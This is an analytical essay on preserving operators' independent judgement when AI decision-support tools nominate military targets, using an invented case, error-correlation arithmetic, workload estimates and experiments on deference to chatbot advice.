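# Keeping human judgement independent when AI tools help to choose military targets

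## AI targeting tools and what independent thinking means for their operators

An AI targeting tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to find, propose, rank or describe possible targets for a person who decides whether to attack them. Official texts call it an AI decision-support system. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention, a targeting tool only produces a list, a score, a marked map or a paragraph of text. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the tool's mistakes do harm only if somebody believes them and acts on them.

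Armed forces have used computerised aids for decades, many of them programs that follow fixed rules. Newer tools learn statistical patterns from data and can combine more satellite images, intercepted calls and phone locations than any staff could review. Israel's forces have reportedly used them in Gaza, as have belligerents in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study that compares US military cadets with the general public, reports that the United States uses them to speed up targeting in its war against Iran.

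An operator here is anyone who works with an AI tool's output before a strike, whether analyst, targeting officer or commander. In principle a person still decides which targets to strike, but operators can make that decision while doing little of the thinking behind it. Any method for keeping their thinking independent, and any test of whether it has worked, has to count both the times they follow the tool when it is wrong and the times they overrule it when it is right.

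Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort AI targeting tools by whether they describe what the data contain, predict what may happen or prescribe what to do, and many systems do more than one of these. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, separate tools that process intelligence from tools that nominate targets. Both kinds can make the same mistake, but a nominating tool lets people hand over the choice of whom to kill. Even where people keep that choice, the way a recommendation is framed may make them more likely to accept it.

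### One nomination through the targeting cycle

Targeting means selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the work into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available capabilities, the commander's decision, the mission, and an assessment afterwards. The phases overlap, and the work can return to earlier ones. Planned targets go through the phases at some length, while targets of opportunity, which usually arise within the current 24 hours of operations, go through a quicker version.

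In an invented case, a division fighting around a river town wants to cut the enemy's supply of artillery shells for two weeks. The commander's guidance supplements this aim with priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and any delegation of the power to validate them. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support for setting such aims is still more an aspiration than a reality, although computer wargames may influence those aims. For a tool to help find targets, someone has to translate the aim into a pattern that software can search for. Here, an "ammunition store" becomes a place where heavy trucks arrive at night and stay less than an hour. Blanchard and Bruun note that people may have to define such general target types as early as the system's design, so an engineer may have decided what a store looks like long before the division reached the river.

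The tool now finds sixty matching buildings, ranks them and shows the analyst the top twenty. Building 114 is fourth, with a score of 0.87. This is a nomination, a proposal to treat a person, object or place as a target. The analyst sees 114 because of its ranking, but does not see a quarry outside the town, where the enemy actually keeps shells but moves them by day in vans. The software may also fill in the paperwork. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, calls for five basic details about each target (identification, location, function, significance and description), and the function field for 114 already reads "ammunition storage".

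The next step is target validation, the check that a nominated target is what the nomination claims and that the force may lawfully attack it. NATO keeps unvalidated entries on a separate candidate list. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* puts a further stage, vetting, between nomination and validation. Nadibaidze and colleagues include validation and assessing whether an attack would be lawful among the tasks that AI tools can help to manage. In the invented case, a conscientious human officer validates the target. The folder contains six photographs of trucks, all taken at night, and she confirms the dates, the coordinates and the trucks. A daytime photograph of people queuing with flour sacks is in another archive, where the software gave it a low relevance score. Every item she checked is genuine, but she has tested the nomination only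 against evidence that the tool selected.

Staff then choose a weapon and estimate the civilian casualties and damage that the operation might inadvertently cause, which NATO calls collateral damage estimation. Software can compare weapons based on their effect, the location, the likely civilian damage and the rules of engagement. Some commentators expect it to improve these estimates, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure, and it might. For Building 114, the tool uses active mobile phones to estimate how many people are nearby, so it misses families who switch their phones off to save the battery. The estimate also relies on the label "ammunition storage", which implies that almost nobody sleeps there.

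The commander has the most authority over a strike at the point where they see the least of the evidence. By then the case fits on one page, with a photograph, the score, a weapon, an expected casualty figure and the options of striking tonight or tomorrow night. The page doesn't include the option of sending a drone over at noon to gather more evidence.

During the strike, a tool can keep updating the target's position and alert the operator when a chosen condition is met. In this case the condition is the arrival of four trucks, and no one has set the tool to alert the operator if a bus arrives. At this stage it can be hard to distinguish a tool that advises from an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence system, which leaves engagement to its operator in manual mode but engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

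After the strike, software can compare images from before and after, and the comparison shows that the roof of building 114 is gone. If nobody also checks whether the building ever held shells, the strike goes into the records as a success and the next operator trusts the tool more.

Most of what shapes a targeting decision happens before the commander sees anything. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform some 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. A safeguard that applies only at final approval therefore comes after most of the work has been done.

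### Cognitive autonomy

Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay in the Stanford International Policy Review, uses the term "cognitive autonomy" for what the people in this case were losing. In the essay, cognitive autonomy depends on control over the "choice architecture", meaning the number and variety of options on offer, because whoever sets the options can steer the choice without the chooser noticing. It also requires understanding the context, the influences at work and the goal well enough to tell when a choice should stand and when it should change. In observable terms, it is the operator's ability to reach, defend and change a judgement by their own reasoning, including about options the tool did not offer. A commander who looked at the page on 114 and asked for the noon flight would be exercising cognitive autonomy.

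An obvious objection is that commanders have never had full control over their options, since staff always prepared them and no commander ever read all the intelligence, so the lack of full control cannot be what is new. The essay partly concedes this by treating autonomy as a matter of degree and leaving open, as a normative judgement, how much to keep and in which contexts. Its more useful claim is that human oversight of the machine is plausible if people keep their own sources of information, but may be an illusion if they rely on the same inputs as the machine.

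That claim is why independent analysis is needed, meaning a judgement formed before seeing the tool's conclusion and, where possible, from other evidence. Using other evidence matters as much as forming the judgement first. If the validating officer had written down her view of 114 before she saw the score, the score could not have influenced that view, but the six night photographs still could have.

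Cognitive autonomy is easy to confuse with related ideas such as formal authority, which is the power to approve or refuse and can be assigned or delegated by doctrine. A commander may have full authority and still be the "rubber stamp" that Nadibaidze and colleagues warn of, while a junior analyst with none may be the only person who has thought the case through.

In the Stanford essay, agency means control over one's actions, so people can act freely on reasoning that is not their own. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) uses the word more broadly to mean a capacity to act and to make choices that involve the practice of reason. She argues that people and machines come to share this capacity when they work together. Her definition therefore overlaps with cognitive autonomy, unlike the essay's.

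Diplomats and lawyers use the phrase "meaningful human control". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls it a long-standing "normative anchor" for lawful and ethical military decisions. Bode traces how the debate first applied it to the last stage of targeting, where people were described as in, on or off the loop. A human in the loop must authorise the attack, a human on the loop supervises and may have a short time to veto it, and off the loop there is no human involvement. She argues that a person at that last stage may provide only the appearance of control, and that the phrase draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing the data. Building 114 would pass an in-the-loop test. Meaningful human control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, whereas cognitive autonomy concerns an operator's reasoning, and the first does not guarantee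 the second.

### The errors on both sides

Definitions of automation bias differ, and the differences affect how it can be measured. Bode defines it as placing more confidence in a machine's output than in one's own critical deliberation. Taken literally, that would count a sensible person as biased for trusting a machine that is more accurate than they are. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes it as over-reliance on automated suggestions and disregard of contradictory information. This is closer to the safest definition, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Diagnosing the bias under that definition requires some idea of how accurate the machine is.

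Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as when a division bombs a recommended target that was in fact a food store. An omission error is failing to act because no prompt appeared. For example, without a warning, nobody checks a quarry or asks who sleeps in the cellar next door to a target. Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no advice to review afterwards.

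Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. An officer misled by the tool last month may now reject its sound nominations too. *What is Human in Judgment?* examines both failings together, in a target identification task where help came from an algorithm or a human analyst. This is the right approach because a measure that reduces one failing can easily increase the other.

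Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a tool, happens more slowly and leaves operators without the skills they need to notice either error. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* warns that growing reliance erodes critical decision-making skills. The Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* recommends selective training programmes to preserve or regain such skills, and a slower roll-out of software that displaces them.

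### Why more independence is not always better

Advice about Building 114 is right if the building is an ammunition store and the force may lawfully attack it in the way proposed, and wrong otherwise. The operator can follow or reject the advice, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The force destroys an ammunition store. | The store goes on supplying the guns. If such refusals are a habit, this is algorithm aversion. |
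| **Advice is wrong** | The force bombs a food store: a commission error. | The food store stands, and the override was correct. |

An omission error belongs in the lower left cell if the tool's failure to flag something counts as advice that there is nothing to look into. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right (upper left cell) and overruling it when it is wrong (lower right cell).

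The aim cannot be as much independence as possible, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool makes 100 nominations and 90 are right. An operator who approves everything causes 10 wrongful strikes and misses no real targets. A second operator rejects whatever she cannot prove herself, including 8 of the wrong nominations and 30 of the right ones, so she causes 2 wrongful strikes and misses 30 real targets. A third, who has his own source, rejects 7 wrong nominations and 5 right ones, so he causes 3 wrongful strikes and misses 5 real targets. The second operator overruled the tool 38 times and the third only 12 times, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of who reasoned well. Which of the two did better depends on how much worse it is to bomb a food store than to leave an ammunition store standing. These counts alone cannot settle that, since NATO requires a legal assessment before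 any engagement.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes a real case in which less intervention is safer. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. They stay responsible and watch closely. The case shows that maximal human control can be the wrong goal, but it is a poor guide to how much control targeting needs. A catapult launch is much the same each time and a failure is obvious within seconds, whereas the truth about a building may never come out. Targeting also involves what *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, calls a cognitive adversary, an opponent who sets out to disrupt and defeat one's actions. Such an opponent might well park trucks outside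 a bakery to mislead the operator.

Independent thought also takes time, and time spent on one nomination leaves less for the others. Optimising autonomy therefore means concentrating independent thought where it is most valuable, which is where the tool is weak, where the harm is grave and irreversible, and where the operator has evidence that the tool lacks.

### The measures

Proposals for keeping operators' judgement independent change either the tool or the organisation around it. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, recommends structured intervention points and enforced review cycles for people supervising a largely automated process, to counter their expected drift into passive monitoring. Several of the proposed changes to tools are forms of cognitive forcing, which means interface features that make the user think before accepting advice. The organisational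 proposals include keeping a record of provenance, which is the set of sources, people and software that produced a piece of intelligence. Without that record, two reports that came from the same program can look like independent confirmation of each other.

| Kind | Measure | How it is meant to work | Step it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Judge-first procedure | The operator records a judgement before the tool's advice appears. | Validation, harm estimate |
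| Design | Required reasons | The interface accepts an approval or refusal only with a stated reason. | Validation, decision |
| Design | Delays | The software holds back its advice, or the approval button, for a set time. | Validation, decision |
| Design | Display of confidence and sources | The screen shows how certain the output is and what evidence it rests on. | Nomination, validation, harm estimate |
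| Design | Machine-made counter-arguments | Software sets out the case against a nomination. | Validation, decision |
| Organisation | Separate validation team | People who had no part in the nomination check it, if possible from other evidence. | Validation |
| Organisation | Second reader | Another operator judges the same case without seeing the first answer. | Validation, harm estimate |
| Organisation | Seeded errors | Supervisors insert known false items to see whether operators catch them, and remove them before any strike. | Nomination, validation |
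| Organisation | Practice without the tool | Operators regularly do the task unaided, to prevent deskilling. | Finding targets, validation, harm estimate |
| Organisation | Training | Operators learn where the tool tends to fail and where it is reliable. | All steps |
| Organisation | Limits on tempo | Commanders cap the number of nominations per operator and shift. | Validation, decision |
| Organisation | Provenance labels | Each item carries its provenance with it. | Nomination through to decision |
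| Organisation | Incident records | The force logs wrongful strikes, near misses and sound nominations that operators refused. | Assessment, then the next cycle |

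## What probability and workload predict about a human check

Most of these measures rely on a person to catch the tool's mistakes. How often that happens depends on the person's accuracy, and at least as much on whether the person and the tool are wrong about the same cases. Elementary probability gives the exact relation, and some of its predictions are unwelcome.

### When a second judgement removes errors

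Let pA be the share of the tool's nominations that are wrong. The reviewer is the operator who validates them, and pH is the share of the reviewer's judgements that are wrong, whether by approving a wrong nomination or by refusing a sound one. A wrong nomination passes only when tool and reviewer are both in error, and the probability of that is

P(both wrong) = pA·pH + r·√(pA(1 − pA)·pH(1 − pH))

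Here r is the correlation between the two errors. It is positive when the tool and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases, negative when they tend to fail on different ones, and zero when a mistake by the tool makes a mistake by the reviewer neither more nor less likely. The square root is the product of the two errors' standard deviations, counting each error as 1 and each correct judgement as 0. Multiplying it by r gives the difference between the probability of joint failure and pA·pH. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it requires no assumptions about psychology.

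In a hypothetical case, a tool makes 1,000 nominations, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and the reviewer misjudges 30 per cent of the 1,000. If the tool's and reviewer's errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the reviewer approves 30 of the 100 wrong nominations and holds back 270 of the 900 sound ones. With r = 0.3, the extra term is about 0.041, which adds about 41 wrong approvals and brings the total to about 71. The reviewer still makes 300 mistakes in all, so the number of sound nominations held back falls to about 229.

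Both reviewers are right 700 times, but the independent reviewer's approval is much stronger evidence that a nomination is correct. Before any review, 10 per cent of the nominations were wrong. Among those the independent reviewer approves, 4.5 per cent are wrong. Among those the reviewer with r = 0.3 approves, 9.6 per cent are wrong, so that reviewer's approval tells a commander almost nothing about whether a nomination is correct.

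The independent reviewer stops 70 wrong nominations but also holds back 270 sound ones, roughly four for each error removed. With a correlation of r = 0.3, the reviewer stops 29 and holds back 229, or about eight for each error removed. A force that considered a wrongful strike five times as bad as a missed ammunition store would gain from the independent check but lose from the correlated one.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends heavily on whether that person can overturn a refusal or must also approve each nomination. Suppose the second reviewer is as fallible as the first and fully independent. If the second reviewer looks again at the 340 refused nominations and may release them, 51 wrong nominations pass in total and 81 sound ones stay blocked. If the force instead requires both reviewers to approve each nomination, 9 wrong ones pass and 459 sound ones are blocked.

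### What makes the errors coincide

Seeing the tool's verdict first is the most obvious cause. Suppose the reviewer adopts the verdict in half of the cases and judges the other half alone, with the usual 30 per cent error rate. The reviewer then passes 65 wrong nominations and holds back 135 sound ones. More than twice as many wrong nominations get through, even though the reviewer's overall error rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent. A reviewer who adopted every verdict would be 90 per cent accurate but would stop no wrong nominations. How far real people defer to a verdict they have seen has to be measured in experiments.

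Shared inputs make a review less effective even if the reviewer never sees the tool's verdict. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong nominations look sound to anyone who has only the tool's folder, as Building 114 did with its six night photographs. The reviewer approves all 60, plus 30 per cent of the other 40, for a total of 72. The reviewer still holds back 270 sound nominations, so errors make up a slightly larger share of the approved nominations than they did before review. A judge-first procedure would not change these numbers, because the reviewer would still have only the tool's folder.

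Each stage of filtering makes this worse. If software and staff forward one item in ten at each of four stages, the commander sees one item in 10,000. The commander sees a photograph of people queuing for flour only if all four stages select it.

Stanford FSI's warning about identical inputs is right about errors in the inputs, but software can also misread good inputs. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine software that flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who reviews the video and sees no weapon. If people and software misread video in different ways, a human can still provide a real check by reviewing the same footage.

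Some cases are also hard for both the tool and the reviewer. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 nominations come from cloudy days, when the tool is wrong in 30 per cent of cases and the reviewer in 60 per cent. On clear days the rates are 5 and 22.5 per cent. The overall averages are still 10 and 30 per cent, and on any given day the errors are independent. But 45 wrong nominations pass, instead of the 30 that the averages alone would predict. Neither hiding the tool's verdict from the reviewer nor adding a second camera under the same cloud would help much.

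The table collects these cases, all of them invented.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations that pass (of 100) | Sound nominations held back (of 900) | Wrong share of what passes | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% | – |
| Judges alone, from separate evidence | 30 | 270 | 4.5% | 0 |
| Same error rate, but errors partly coincide | 71 | 229 | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Adopts the tool's verdict half the time | 65 | 135 | 7.8% | 0.38 |
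| Judges alone, but only from the tool's folder | 72 | 270 | 10.3% | 0.27 |
| Judges alone, but cloud hinders both | 45 | 255 | 6.5% | 0.11 |
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 10% | 1 |

The value of r alone is not enough to rank these reviewers. The reviewer who adopts half the verdicts has a higher r than the one confined to the folder, yet makes fewer errors of both kinds, because deferring to a tool that is right nine times in ten also leads them to approve many sound nominations they would otherwise have rejected.

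### The time for each nomination

Five analysts on eight-hour shifts have 2,400 minutes between them, which is 24 minutes per nomination at 100 nominations a day and 2.4 minutes at 1,000. These figures leave no time for breaks or handovers. Nominations that arrive unevenly will also pile up, because a team with no spare time cannot clear a backlog. If one commander has eight hours for the 660 nominations that an independent reviewer approves, the commander has 44 seconds for each.

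AI targeting tools create this pressure by reducing the staff time needed to nominate a target. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a military platform for AI-assisted targeting and other staff work, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the output was the same, staff time per target fell by 99 per cent, so a target that once took ten person-hours would now take six minutes.

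Much of the lost time was probably clerical. Drawing on four years of watching the corps experiment with such systems, Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that software now does more of the sorting and correlating, so the staff spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. The staff could spend a larger share of their day on judgement and still give each target less thought. If only one of the ten hours in 2003 went on judgement, spending all six minutes on it now would still give each target only a tenth of the thinking time it used to get.

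A shortage of time can make reviewers careless, and it also limits the evidence they can check. In 2.4 minutes an analyst can read the tool's folder, but cannot wait for a drone to fly over at noon or for another agency to search its files. Hurried analysts are therefore more likely to rely on the folder alone, the case in the table where 72 wrong nominations pass. One alternative is to give a random 100 nominations the full 24 minutes each and strike nothing else. An independent reviewer would then pass 3 wrong nominations and 63 sound ones, while the other 900 nominations, most of them sound, would wait. Limits on tempo would thus let fewer wrong nominations pass but delay many sound ones. Whether a commander can accept that depends on what the waiting targets are doing in the meantime.

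Independence also takes time, because independent judges disagree more often. The reviewer with r = 0 disagrees with the tool 340 times, compared with about 258 times with r = 0.3. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reports a NATO official's hypothetical example, in which two allies each have a national AI model trained on their own imagery, with their own labels and priorities. Their reports to a NATO commander contradict each other, and the official asked which one the commander should use, and on what basis. The disagreement is useful, since two copies of the same model would probably have agreed whether or not they were right. But someone has to settle each disagreement, and at 24 minutes each, 340 of them take 136 hours, or 17 analyst shifts.

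### Sensitivity, threshold and rare errors

So far the reviewer's error rate has been a fixed number. In signal detection theory, it depends on the reviewer's sensitivity and threshold. Each nomination arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong nominations arouse more on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. They are usually drawn as bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong nominations from sound ones, measured as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold is the degree of suspicion at which the reviewer refuses a nomination.

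The independent reviewer in the invented case misjudges 30 per cent of sound nominations and 30 per cent of wrong ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.05 and a threshold halfway between the two averages. If the reviewer becomes slower to refuse and holds back only 90 sound nominations, 59 wrong ones pass. Becoming quicker to refuse, so that only 10 wrong ones pass, means holding back about 533 sound ones. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only greater sensitivity, through better evidence, more time or more skill, reduces both.

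A screen that requires a written reason for every approval, but none for a refusal, may just make refusing easier. People would then catch more errors because they refused more often, even though they were no better at recognising errors.

The theory also gives a reason why reviewers miss rare errors more often. Suppose a reviewer with the same sensitivity wants to make as few mistakes of either kind as possible. With 900 sound nominations and 100 wrong ones, most suspicions are false alarms, so the best threshold for refusing is very high. The reviewer refuses about 6 wrong nominations and 4 sound ones and lets 94 wrong ones pass, which makes 98 mistakes instead of 300. If the tool is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the reviewer refuses almost nothing.

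Rewarding reviewers for overall accuracy is enough to produce this effect, even if they aren't lazy. When the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the halfway threshold is best only if passing a wrong nomination is nine times as bad as holding back a sound one. When the tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it has to be 99 times as bad. To keep that threshold, an organisation that buys a better tool would therefore have to give more weight to each remaining error, just as those errors become easier to forget.

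Attention may fade too, which would lower sensitivity. Pfaff cites Zerilli and colleagues for the claim that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because a system that often fails keeps people alert. This seems too strong as a general rule. If the tool's error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, only 10 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, so even a reviewer who misses them all passes fewer wrong nominations than the 30 that passed before.

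The claim becomes more plausible if trust in the tool leads the force to nominate more targets, or if conditions change, and these are the main cases in which a reliable tool is dangerous. If 1 per cent of 10,000 nominations are wrong, that is 100 errors, and a reviewer who now misses 80 per cent of them lets 80 through. The same happens if the enemy changes its habits and the tool's error rate goes back to 10 per cent while the reviewer keeps checking as if it were still 1 per cent.

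### Judging the whole system by its fit

Pfaff thinks that past reliability is a poor basis for trust in much of what military AI now produces. He accepts it as a basis for trusting software that labels a vehicle as a tank, because an operator can check the image. But nobody can compare a recommended plan or a prediction of enemy intent with the truth in advance, and sometimes not even afterwards. A plan may have failed despite being the best one available, or succeeded despite resting on a spurious correlation. He gives the example of a classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the background.

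He would instead judge how well the whole system of people, software, data and procedures fits the environment in which it has to fight. He divides fit into three kinds. Representational fit is whether the system shows the battlefield accurately and intelligibly, with its uncertainty visible. Inferential fit is whether the hypotheses it supports are plausible, coherent and useful for action. Output and adaptability fit is whether the system produces good decisions and learns from their results.

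Part of this account is compatible with the error model. Pfaff proposes measuring anomaly detection by precision, the share of alarms that are true, and recall, the share of real anomalies that the system finds. He means these measures for software, but they also work for a human reviewer. In the invented case, the independent reviewer has a recall of 70 per cent and a precision of 21 per cent. With r = 0.3, recall falls to 29 per cent and precision to 11 per cent. Pfaff also proposes a test of plausibility, in which people list rival hypotheses and score each on how far it explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. This test might have led someone to ask whether Building 114 was a food store, but the scores would still rest on six night photographs unless somebody looked for more evidence.

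Pfaff's objection holds for questions without a checkable answer. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which more data can help to solve, and mysteries, which involve things like intent and deception. The question of whether Building 114 holds shells is a puzzle, so pA and pH have a clear meaning. It is closer to a mystery whether destroying the building would silence the enemy's guns for two weeks, and an error rate for that judgement would be largely made up. The model is useful for target validation, where many of the most serious mistakes are mistakes of fact, and much less useful for choosing a plan.

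Fit also covers change over time, which a count from a single day leaves out. Pfaff retells the story of Natufian hunters who killed only male gazelles, to preserve the herd, and chose the largest. The animals gradually shrank until the herd provided little food. A targeting system could decline in a similar way unless it learns from its results, which requires knowing what they were. Pfaff's criteria for a good decision include consistency with the ground truth, so applying them requires some of the same facts as calculating an error rate.

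One of Pfaff's standards could even weaken a human check. He adopts "cognitive resonance" from Putnoki and Orosz, who define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a commander expects the enemy to hide shells near the railway, and the tool has adapted to that expectation. Of the tool's mistaken nominations, the commander will then find those along the railway most convincing, so r goes up. Pfaff himself warns that trust based on experience can reinforce cognitive biases. The danger comes from the tool matching its users' conclusions. Resonance might still help if it means that the tool sets out its evidence in a way its users can follow, because this could raise their sensitivity.

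### Practical judgement and intuition

Wood and Rebera argue that people can responsibly use opaque systems, where users cannot see how inputs lead to outputs, by relying on practical judgement, character and trained intuition. An experienced soldier notices what matters in a situation without applying a rule. If anyone could write that ability down as rules, engineers would probably have built it into the software already.

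For the error model, this is a reason to expect a low r, because a person who notices different things from the software should also make different mistakes. It is not a reason to expect a low pH, and Wood and Rebera give no error rates. They also name biases that could raise r, including automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. One can count how often a person's intuitive judgements turned out right without being able to say how the person reached them, even if Wood and Rebera are right that many valuable human traits cannot be quantified.

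Wood and Rebera's discussion of "naked soldier" cases shows a gap in the arithmetic. A tool may correctly identify an enemy combatant whom the force may lawfully attack, but a soldier may hesitate because the man is bathing or sitting in the sun. The definitions used here count refusing that nomination as an error. Wood and Rebera think the soldier is responding to something morally relevant that the tool missed. They leave open whether such killing is morally permissible, but automatically counting restraint as an error assumes that it is.

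They also compare a skilled operator with an animal handler who reads subtle signs of what the animal is about to do. Knowing a tool this well could save time. If the five analysts know that the tool does badly under cloud, they can spend ten minutes on each of the 200 cloudy-day nominations and half a minute on each of the other 800. The longer checks would cover 60 of the 100 wrong nominations, but the other 40 would get only half a minute each.

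Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a finite resource, like a meter running from 100 to 0, that fatigue, stress and overload deplete. They argue that commanders should avoid opaque systems by default and use one only when they would otherwise run out of judgement before the critical decisions were over. On this view, anyone who delegates work and finishes the day with plenty of judgement left has delegated too early.

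The rule makes sense for a system that takes decisions away from people, such as one that intercepts incoming missiles. But a nominating tool saves the effort of searching and may produce 1,000 nominations for people to validate, so a tired staff that switches it on could end up with more decisions to make. Ending the day near zero is also a problem, because reviewers in that state are poor at catching errors and perhaps poor at noticing their own decline. Wood and Rebera answer that superiors should know their subordinates' limits and take decisions away from them when necessary, which works if the superiors are less tired.

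They present human judgement as one layer in the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, where every layer has holes and an accident happens only if the holes line up. In the error model, if three independent reviewers must all approve a nomination and each passes 30 per cent of the wrong ones, about 3 of the 100 wrong nominations would get through, but 591 of the 900 sound ones would be held back. If all three reviewers have only the tool's folder, and 60 of the wrong nominations look sound in it, about 61 wrong nominations would get through.

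## Laboratory experiments on ways of presenting AI advice

Psychologists began running experiments on how often people defer to a computer's verdict well before the current generation of AI. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended what to do. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, half of them with the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments outperformed those who also had the computer.

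Later experiments mostly test which ways of presenting advice make people defer to it less. A fair test has to count how often people follow and override both right and wrong advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about market listings, does.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, with 1,372 participants in all. Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o,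 as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short rationale.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right on questions where the chatbot was right and 31.5 per cent where it was wrong.

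Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 100. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to get more wrong answers from it. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each question. Confidence was again higher with the chatbot (82.2 against 77.5) and about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since a rating ten points higher went with 22 per cent higher odds of a correct answer. A commander therefore learns something from an analyst's confidence, but part of that confidence may come from having used the tool.

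Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning. They measured people's answers, so anyone who consulted the chatbot and then repeated its wrong answer counts as having surrendered. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they repeated its answer on 73.2 per cent of questions. They overrode it and answered correctly on 19.7 per cent, and overrode it but still answered wrongly on 7.1 per cent.

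The 73.2 per cent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone missed more than half of the questions, so many who repeated its error might have made it unaided. In terms of the error model, the experiment's design made the chatbot's errors correlate with its users' errors. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups, although it includes questions on which nobody opened the chat.

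In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had a 30-second countdown for each question. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each question whether they had been right. In the table of results, the first two columns of figures cover only questions on which people consulted the chatbot, and the "about 51%" is an average of the two accuracy figures above.

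| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with access to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or reward | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | about 51% |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
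| 3: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The countdown made people less accurate overall but had no statistically reliable effect on how well they told right advice from wrong. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, it lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot's advice was right, so right advice raised accuracy but did not reduce the loss from time pressure. They nevertheless describe the chatbot as a buffer against time pressure, because its regular users still got 71.3 per cent right under the countdown when its advice was right, compared with 34.0 per cent for people who used it once or never. People under the countdown were also worse at correcting the chatbot's mistakes, replacing its wrong answer with the right one only 6.2 per cent of the time.

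Reward and feedback helped more. People who received them followed right advice a little more often and overrode wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people who did not. Because both rates were better, the gain was in sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and not just in readiness to refuse advice. A rough calculation from the group rates puts sensitivity at about 0.3 without reward and feedback and 1.2 with them. People who received both still followed wrong advice more than half of the time.

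They also did no better with the chatbot than without it (63.3 against 64.2 per cent, though the second figure rests on one question per person). A tool that was wrong half of the time apparently didn't help, on average, people who had a reason to think. The experiment combined reward with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. The feedback would be harder to copy in targeting, because it arrived seconds after each answer, whereas the force that bombed Building 114 may never learn what was in it. Seeded errors could provide prompt feedback on at least a few items.

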